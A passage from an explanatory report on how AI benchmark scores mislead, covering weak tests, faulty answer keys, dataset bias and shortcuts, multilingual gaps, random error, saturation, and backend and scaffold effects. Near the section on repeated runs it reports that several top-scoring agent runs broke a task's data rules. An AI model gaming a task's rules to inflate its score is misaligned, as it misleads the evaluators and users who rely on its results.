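Some of these passes need no memory, because some SWE-bench Pro tasks have weak tests that let a model pass with an incomplete repair. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of the 105 passes in the bottom row must have come from tasks with other faults, such as requirements that the description doesn't mention. The model may have remembered those requirements or guessed them from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too strictly. The share of tasks that the model correctly solved could therefore be higher or lower than its score of 80.3%.

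The audits could also miss errors because of how they selected questions. OpenAI chose the tasks for its first audit because a model had failed them, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find tests that are too lenient. The cleanup of the 15 older benchmarks covered only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it missed any question where every model agreed with a wrong key.

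### Would private tests solve the problem?

After the first audit, OpenAI called for more benchmarks with original, privately written tasks. Keeping the questions secret makes leaks less likely, but anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send it the questions and trust the company not to train on them. Zhang and colleagues tested models this way with GSM1k and kept some extra problems in reserve in case the rest leaked. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train it on the outputs of another model that has been exposed to them.

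Secrecy also makes a faulty key harder to find. Gema and colleagues could check MMLU, and OpenAI could check SWE-bench, because the questions and answers were public. If the virology questions had been secret, outsiders would have seen only that every leading model scored below 61%, and might have concluded that AI was bad at virology. (Private tests also don't stop the best models' scores from crowding together near the top.)

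A tester can reduce both risks by having outside experts check the key in confidence and publishing the questions once the test has served its purpose. Zhang and colleagues planned something like the second step, promising to release GSM1k when three open models from different families reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first.

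## Bias in the training data and in the test data

A test can mislead if its choice of questions is skewed, even if none of them have leaked and the answer key is perfect. This is bias in the statistical sense, which means that the data misrepresent the population someone wants to know about. Bias in the social sense means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, give the example of a collection of photographs of indoor furniture, which has hardly any social bias but represents the visible world very badly.

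Statistical bias can cause social bias because training usually rewards a system for its average performance. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the training examples, and a change to the system would raise accuracy by 1 point for everyone else but lower it by 15 points for that group. The average rises by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.2 points, so training favors the change. If the group made up 20% of the examples, the same change would lower the average by 2.2 points. If the group is also 5% of the test data, the test will show the change as an improvement.

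Social bias can also come from data that represent their source accurately. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past decisions about applicants. The tool preferred men, and removing applicants' names didn't help because it could infer their sex from other clues, such as the name of a women's college. In a test made from the same past decisions, this preference would have counted as accuracy.

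### When the training and test data share a skew

Suppose a developer trains a system to tell cows from camels. In 95% of the photographs, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and the test photographs come from the same collection. One system looks only at the ground, while another looks at the animal and gets 93% right wherever it stands:

| Test photographs | Looks at the ground | Looks at the animal |
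|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 95% | 93% |
| Half of each animal on each ground | 50% | 93% |
| Pattern reversed | 5% | 93% |

The usual test ranks the wrong system first. Checks for overfitting don't detect the error, because the system that relies on the ground scores 95% on the training data, the test data and any new photographs from the same source. A larger test would only measure that score more precisely.

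The test contains some evidence of the problem, since this system gets every typical photograph right and every unusual one wrong. But a tester would have to think of sorting the photographs by the type of ground to notice it. If every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, even sorting them would not reveal the problem.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the data without being what makes it right. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the positions, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, position and size would all have worked on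 the original test, so nothing in the data indicated which one the researchers intended.

Networks trained on real photographs make similar mistakes. Some fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and one labelled a green hillside with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut could explain its score. This is a sensible default, but a critic should name the shortcut and test for it, because an unknown shortcut could explain almost any score.

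### A pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

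Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it, with ties counting half. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the others did, so ranking Mount Sinai's X-rays higher is right for about 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie, which brings the total to about 0.86.

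A network could easily use the hospital system as a clue to whether a patient has pneumonia, since one that the team trained to recognize the system was right more than 99.9% of the time for the two hospitals. To test whether a pneumonia detector would use this clue, the team built training sets that differed only in how common the disease was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the detector did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the disease was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the detector did better on its own test set but not in Indiana.

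The network's score fell from 0.931 on the mixed test to 0.815 in Indiana because the clue about the hospital had inflated the first score. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either of its own hospitals. The Indiana figure is imprecise, though, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital did sometimes get worse elsewhere. The one trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 on that hospital's X-rays to 0.717 on the NIH's.

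A patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases is more likely to have pneumonia, so the hospital is a legitimate clue. But it doesn't help a doctor decide which patients at her own hospital have the disease.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same problem in COVID-19 detectors, which were accurate on X-rays from sources they had been trained on but poor on others. They point to differences between X-ray machines as a possible clue. Performance can fall even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same place, collected over a partly later period. Researchers now know that they should test on outside data, but *A retrospective study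 of deep learning generalization across two centers* says that they often don't.

Networks can also recognize the source of ordinary photographs. In 2011 Torralba and Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a game in which a program must identify which collection an image comes from. Programs did this with high accuracy, and those trained on one collection did poorly on others. Researchers responded by building much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He repeated the game with three of these, each containing between 12 million and a billion images. Their network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

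If any two of the three collections had been fair samples of the same photographs, no program could have told those two apart, and the best possible score would have been about 67%. At most one of the three can therefore be a fair sample of the world's photographs. The result doesn't show how much the differences matter for any particular use.

### Error rates hidden by an average

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. In two existing benchmarks, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a more even mix of skin types. The table shows the share of faces that each program got wrong:

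| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Everyone, with the mix of people in IJB-A | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The last row shows the overall error we would calculate if each group's error rate stayed the same but the test had the same mix of people as IJB-A, one of the two older benchmarks. In IJB-A, 59.4% of the people are lighter-skinned men and 4.4% are darker-skinned women. That mix alone would have cut each of the three programs' overall error by more than half.

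The companies didn't disclose their training data, so the study can't show that skewed data caused the errors. Poor photographs don't seem to be the main reason, because the South African photographs were the most consistent in pose and lighting, and all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women.

These error rates are out of date, since all three companies soon released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* (2020) later tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, and found the largest gaps in this task at Clarifai, the only one of them that nobody had publicly audited for it. This may be because companies mainly fix the gaps that outsiders measure.

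The debate has since moved to face recognition, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, modern systems make an error about once in 1,000 tries under good conditions but still make more errors on women and on Black people. By March 2026, there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. According to the report, the police were also at fault because they relied on poor images and arrested people without other evidence.

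The cause may also depend on the kind of error. *FRTE Demographics*, by the American standards institute NIST, explains that a face recognition program may wrongly match two different people if their group was under-represented in its training data. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend more on image quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. More balanced training data wouldn't correct the underexposure. Greater equality doesn't have to reduce accuracy, however. NIST (2019) found that the most equitable programs for searching a large database of photographs were also among the most accurate.

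### Whose knowledge do the questions ask for?

Developers often test language models in languages other than English by translating MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The translated questions keep their original subject matter, so a test in Swahili can still include questions about American accounting.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had 200 people review 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject. They judged that 28% require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions about a particular region, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. The share of culturally sensitive questions is 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and technology. One set of questions about ethics explicitly asks for "moral standards in the US". (The share for the whole of MMLU may differ from 28%, because the sample takes 50 questions from each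 subject regardless of its size.)

The team also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared both rankings with the one for the full sample. On average across languages, the models moved a total of 7.3 places on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the others. This difference is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it seems, because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample and so must produce a similar ranking. There are fewer sensitive questions, so chance affects their ranking more, and over half of them come from the humanities.

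Instead of translating questions, benchmark developers can collect them locally. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes INCLUDE, a benchmark built from local exams, with questions about regional history, culture and politics. This removes much of the American skew but makes languages harder to compare. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge point out in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) that if the German questions are about driving licences and the French ones are about something else, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with language.

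### The same question in another language

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) isolates the effect of language by giving five models the same articles in 18 languages. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, and the models always answered in English. On the harder questions, the average score was 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 (about 17%) lower with articles in other languages. The gap was no smaller for articles published after a model's training data ended, so it probably isn't explained by models having seen the articles in training.

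A shortage of training text explains only part of the gap. The gap tended to be larger for languages with fewer digital resources, but even Portuguese, which has plenty, scored 0.061 below English. The scoring rule, which counts how many words an answer shares with an English reference answer, may also contribute. A model can copy words from an English article, but it has to translate those in a Portuguese one and may choose synonyms. When people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, they preferred the one from the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time, excluding ties. So some of the gap seems to be real, although the raters agreed poorly when they scored answers one at a time.

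The difficulty of a test also affects whether a gap between languages appears. In *XLGoBench* (2026), models solved nearly all the easy algorithmic problems in every language. Gaps appeared only on harder problems and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. The size of the gap also varies between models. On one test in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in languages with few digital resources. Scores for models that anyone can download dropped much further.

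A multilingual benchmark may hardly measure language skill. Skorobogat and colleagues tested three open models, each in two versions, on translated problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The six versions ranked almost the same as on English AIME problems, with only two neighbours swapping places (a rank correlation of 0.94). The correlation between the translated test and voters' ratings on LMArena was −0.09. When the researchers had models translate texts into other languages and back, leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 with well-resourced languages but below 50 with poorly resourced ones. A buyer relying only on the translated mathematics test could easily miss this weakness.

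### Medical questions that don't need the picture

Shortcuts also affect recent medical benchmarks. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading models on six widely used benchmarks that include medical images. The models often answered correctly even when the researchers removed the images, and trivial changes to the prompt changed their answers.

The wording of a test question can give away its answer. If a question asks what a scan of a lifelong smoker with a persistent cough shows, the text already suggests lung cancer, and a doctor might guess the same. A model that guesses this way isn't necessarily flawed, and it may still use the image when there is one. But its score is poor evidence of how well it reads scans. If a model scores 80% with the images and 60% without them, another model that reads scans no better could outscore it by guessing better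 from the text.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to report results for each group separately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. This requires enough people in every group. Their South African photographs included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and all three programs got every one right. But a program with a true error rate of 10% would still do that about 6% of the time. Finer divisions leave even fewer people in each group. Two sexes, six skin types, five age bands and ten regions give 600 combinations, or about two faces for each in a set of 1,270, so some groups would look bad purely by chance.

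Evaluators also have to choose which groups to compare. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it is unclear whether to group people by race or by skin tone, and that nobody knows whether face recognition works equally well for, say, Vietnamese and Korean people. Sometimes the relevant group is a set of images, such as X-rays from one machine. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, therefore also divides photographs by their visual context. After a developer tries to fix a problem, CIFA tests the same groups again to see whether the fix has created new gaps.

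Data from a new source can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of. But a lower score on new data may only mean that the new items are harder, as was probably true of the new ImageNet photographs. The new source may also have the same skew. If cows in another country also stand on grass, the system that recognizes cows by the grass will still score well.

Testers can also alter existing test items, for example by pasting a cow onto sand or removing a scan. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) tests whether medical image models can detect clearly wrong answers. Changing one thing at a time helps identify the cause of a failure, but testers can only check for shortcuts they already suspect. The alteration itself may also cause problems. When Singh and colleagues had people review machine translations of MMLU questions, the reviewers edited 36.9% of them. A low score in some language may therefore partly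 reflect a bad translation.

Even with exact results for every group, calculating an overall score requires deciding how much each group counts. In the faces table, the same Microsoft program has an overall error of 6.3% with one mix of people and 2.2% with another. A buyer whose users were all darker-skinned men should have chosen Face++, although Microsoft had the lower overall error. In medicine, *MedBench v4* (2025) aligns its tasks with Chinese clinical guidelines, which makes sense for a hospital in Shanghai but may not for one in Nairobi. Some people would weight groups by their number of users, while others would judge a system by the group it performs worst on. They disagree about how much errors affecting each group should matter, which statistics can't settle.

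### Does training on nearly everything solve the problem?

Large models may rely less on shortcuts because they train on so much of the internet that they have presumably seen cows on every kind of ground. If 95% of a billion photographs show an animal against its usual background, 50 million do not, and a system can get those right only by looking at the animal. Training until almost no errors remain therefore pushes the system to use the animal rather than the background.

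Newer models have clearly narrowed the gap in translation between well-resourced languages and those with few digital resources. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score for well-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. For languages with few resources, the earliest models averaged about 0.33 and the best recent ones reach about 0.74, though comparing an early average with a recent best exaggerates the improvement.

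A very large sample can be just as skewed as a small one. If a model's training text contains far more English than Telugu, collecting ten times as much from the same websites won't change the proportions. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that shortcuts rarely disappear when developers simply add data, and the datasets that Liu and He's network told apart were already very large. Training on nearly all available data also makes the remaining shortcuts harder to find, because testers have fewer new sources to test on.

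More training data also doesn't correct skew in the test. For example, learning everything written about Telugu literature would barely raise a model's MMLU score.

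## Random error and tests that no longer separate models

Collecting more items from a skewed source leaves the skew in place, but it does reduce random error. Every benchmark score depends partly on luck, and testers can estimate how much. Few of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed made this estimate when they compared models.

### Luck in the items and luck in the answers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) distinguishes two sources of random error in a test score. The first is the selection of items, since another set of equally good items might have suited the model better or worse. The second is variation in the model's answers, since it may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

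Suppose the Steady and Erratic models from the comparison of repeated attempts would each solve 80% of an endless supply of similar items. Steady always gets the same result on a given item, so its score on a given test never changes, though it might have scored higher or lower on a test with different items. Erratic has an 80% chance of solving each item, so its score varies from run to run even on the same test.

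With one attempt at each item, both scores have the same standard error,

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of items. For 80% on 500 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so this one has a margin of about 3.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

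Running the test ten times and averaging the scores cuts Erratic's standard error to about 0.6 points, but Steady's stays at 1.8. Real models fall between the two. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the test, and two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from randomness in the model's answers. A second attempt at every item removes a third of the total variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds.

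Some testers set a model's temperature to zero to make its answers less random, but Miller advises against it. If a model normally gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at zero it may always get the first right and the second wrong. Its score then varies less from run to run but depends more on which questions happen to be in the test, and averaging repeated runs can't remove that source of error.

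The formula also assumes that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this clustering in real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

### Comparing two models

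If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points, and a margin of error of about 5 points. When both models take the same test, a tester can reduce this margin by comparing their answers item by item, because an easy set of items raises both scores.

Suppose the two models' outcomes differ on 10% of the items, or 50 of the 500. Only these 50 can separate the models, because both are right or both are wrong on the other 450. The standard error of the gap is now about √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 points, and the margin of error is about 2.8 points. To show a clear lead, a model has to be right on about 32 of the 50.

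Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way. On most tests, the gap between two models had about the same standard error as a single model's score. Two models at 80% therefore typically differ on about 16% of the items, which makes the margin 3.5 points. A margin of 2.8 points is realistic only for unusually similar models.

Wang also found that when a tester compares models item by item, random variation in the models' answers usually matters more than random variation in which items the test includes, so repeated attempts help a great deal. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must be about 11 percentage points apart for an ordinary comparison to separate them. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts lowers it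 to between 2 and 4.

These margins limit false alarms, but a test can still miss a real difference. If one model is truly 2.8 points better and the margin is 2.8 points, the measured gap will exceed the margin only about half the time. Detecting a true gap of three points 80% of the time takes about 870 items if the models differ on 10% of them, and about 1,400 if they differ on 16%. Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 items.

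A leaderboard of 20 equally good models has 190 pairs to compare, and on average nine or ten of them will differ by more than the 95% margin by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes analysing all the models' answers together in a single statistical model. When only two language models are compared, this gives the same result as the item-by-item comparison.

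### Running the same test again

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) directly measured the random variation in agents' answers by running agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. One configuration averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for such a score, so variation in the agent's answers accounts for roughly half of the variance and the choice of tasks for the rest.

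Small differences can grow as an agent works. In two runs of the same task, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both runs had a temperature of zero, but rounding in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a word. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

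Scores vary even more on a small test with an AI judge. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same model 23 times with the same setup on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that test how well agents use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation came from the agent and some from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria for every task in every run. Separating the two would require having the judge mark the same saved attempts repeatedly.

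The small number of tasks may not fully explain this spread. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of success in each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and any tasks that the agent always or never solves would lower it. Something that affected many tasks in the same run, such as a temporarily unavailable tool, could explain a larger spread. But with only 23 runs, the difference between 4.7 and the observed 5.4 could be due to chance.

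Random variation between runs makes it harder to rank AI agents than to get one good result from them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of scaffold and model. Runs of the same combination typically varied more than the six averages did. When they compared two combinations using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Yet keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. Users have to check the attempts first, because ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data.

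### When the best models tie

As models improve, their scores on a test often cluster near the top until the gaps between them are smaller than the random error, and the test is then saturated. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% in September 2026. The test has 198 graduate-level science questions, so the gap between first and third place was about one and a half questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

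To find out how common this is, Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. For each one, they took the scores of the five best models and calculated

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference.

The study's saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation on the study's scale.

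The standard error in R doesn't come from the usual formula. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 500 items then counts as if it had 22. This makes a large difference to the index, as an imaginary test and three of the study's benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with the square root | Index with all items |
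|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary (81% and 78%) | 500 | 3.0 points | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The square root greatly exaggerates the random error. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, a gap of 11.4 points would not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level under this method, even though it is almost nine ordinary standard errors.

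But using all the items would probably make the study's categories too lenient. An index of 0.7 requires a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. With all items, the gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors, which is still too small to separate the models reliably. Yet the resulting index of 0.14 would put the test in the "low" category. Akhtar and colleagues report that the benchmarks' order stays similar when they count all the items (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends heavily on how they defined the index.

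### What protects a benchmark from saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping a test private. They therefore reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all public tests were saturated and secrecy halved the risk, we would expect one of the four private tests to be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Secrecy can also prevent inflated scores but still leave models hard to separate, because good models will all score near the top of an easy test even if they have never seen it.

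Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the index falls as the number of items grows, even if the scores stay the same. With top scores of 81% and 78%, the index is 0.94 for 500 items, 0.82 for 5,000 and 0.54 for 50,000. Larger tests do measure small gaps more precisely, but this follows from the formula for the standard error, so we don't need a survey of benchmarks to show it.

Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This finding is more informative, because the index doesn't take account of who wrote the questions. A plausible reason is that experts write harder questions, which models take longer to master. The evidence is still limited, since the kinds of benchmark also differed in age, and older benchmarks tended to be somewhat more saturated. (Even the trend with age was not statistically significant.)

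### Mastery, a coarse test or faulty items

Saturation can mean that the models have mastered the ability, that the test is too coarse to show the remaining differences, or that the remaining items are faulty. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, and neither does the index, which measures only how close together the scores are. LiveBench got an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since better models might still pull ahead.

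Suppose the five best models all score about 95% on a test with 500 items, so each fails about 25. A tester can learn a lot by running the test several times and looking at which items each model fails.

If all five fail the same items and give the same "wrong" answers, the answer key is the first thing to check. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer-service task in which a user cancels some flights and asks what the others cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. Such errors are common even in carefully made tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. On most of the older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, faulty items caused more than half of the models' apparent mistakes.

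If the failures fall on different items in each run, the models can solve the items but don't do so reliably. A stricter scoring rule may then separate them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently on groups of four related tasks, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of this wider spread is arithmetic, since 0.96⁴ is 0.85 and 0.98⁴ is 0.92. A stricter rule also magnifies random error, so the tester still needs enough items and attempts to tell the models apart.

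If the models keep failing the same valid items, those items show a real weakness. There may be too few of them to separate the models, in which case the tester can write more of the same kind. To stay useful for longer, a test has to be harder in some new way. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends giving up at least one feature of the classic tests, which use only text, take an expert a few hours at most, are easy to grade and contain only tasks that experts can do. Its suggestions include long series of games and unsolved mathematics problems.

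Mastery is the best explanation when the models solve every sound item in every run and do equally well on new items of the same kind. Even then, a perfect score doesn't show that a model never fails. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for 500 right answers out of 500, but a model that fails 0.6% of such items, or about 6,000 in a million, would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

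## Why the same model gets different scores

Running the same test again in the same way usually moves a score by a few points. When two testers run it in different ways, their scores for one model can be more than 40 points apart, far too much for random error to explain. A benchmark supplies the items, but whoever runs it still has to choose:

- the wording and layout of the prompt, and the number of worked examples in it
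- the method of finding the answer in the model's output
- the sampling settings, such as temperature
- the limits on time, tokens and attempts
- the software that runs the model, and often the company that hosts it
- for an agent, the tools and the rest of the scaffold

Epoch AI tests models on GPQA Diamond with no worked examples, no standing instructions and each model's default temperature. Another tester could reasonably choose differently on all three.

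### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its top model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the test programs. Three groups had each written one, using the same questions and five worked examples. Their prompts differed only in details, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the options, but they found the model's answer in different ways:

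- The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else.
- HELM, from Stanford, took whatever the model was most likely to write next, and counted anything but the right letter as wrong.
- The Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and its text.

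| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA beats Falcon under the first two methods and loses to it under the third. The first two agree to within 2.5 points for all eight models tested, even though their prompts differ slightly, so the wording probably wasn't the main reason the scores changed. The Harness method lowered the scores of good models and raised those of poor ones. GPT-NeoX did no better than guessing when it had to pick a letter, but clearly better when the program compared complete answers. It may have known things it couldn't express as a letter, like the small models that improved after practising multiple-choice questions.

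Hugging Face switched to an updated Harness that matched the original program, which made the scores comparable with published ones. That didn't make 63.6% the true score, because picking a letter and recognizing a plausible answer are slightly different skills.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that model rankings on multiple-choice tests were also highly sensitive to small details like the order of the choices. Outsiders often couldn't check a developer's score because they didn't know the exact prompt. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model, while outside researchers got 65.22%, both using five worked examples.

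Prompt wording seems to matter less for newer models that reason before answering. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so those differences could be due to chance.

### Limits, hosts and backends

A model that reasons at length needs enough tokens to finish its answer. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but some companies that host it allow fewer. When Epoch AI compared hosts, some returned empty or truncated answers, and others rejected requests because they were overloaded. One host didn't receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model did equally well at all three levels. If a tester counts such failures as wrong answers, the score partly reflects the host.

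How a tester's program communicates with the model can matter even more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. A likely reason is that the standard interface drops the model's earlier reasoning between steps.

Even on the tester's own computer, the score depends on the inference backend, the program that loads the model's parameters and calculates its output. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on six backends with the same prompts, the same hardware and a temperature of zero. These are the lowest and highest GSM8K scores for four of the models:

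| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.9% | 78.5% |

One backend, Ollama, produced both of the very low scores. Without it, the largest gap on GSM8K falls from 16.6 points to 4.9.

Some of the variation comes from rounding, because backends do the same arithmetic in different orders. Some also comes from default settings. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists Ollama's defaults, which include a penalty for repeating tokens. This penalty could plausibly hurt a model that has to repeat the same numbers throughout a calculation.

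Pape and colleagues compared 20 combinations of backend and benchmark with the standard backend, and the order of the models changed in only one. In that one, DeepSeek's model overtook Qwen3 4B on GPQA Diamond by a single question, 71 to 70. But the team also found that the 35,000 papers it looked at rarely name the backend, so readers usually can't tell whether it affected a close result.

Masoudian and colleagues estimated how much of this variation testers could avoid. They tested three very small models on five backends. By default, one backend stopped after 16 tokens, three stopped after 20 and Ollama had no limit. When every backend used its defaults, the backend itself accounted for about 39% of the variance in scores. The rest came from random sampling and the differing defaults, which testers can remove by using the same settings everywhere. These figures may not apply to large models,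 and one of the three small models was hardly affected.

### What a scaffold does

The prompt and settings for a multiple-choice question apply to one answer. An agent may take 50 steps on a task, and the scaffold affects every one of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe roughly this cycle:

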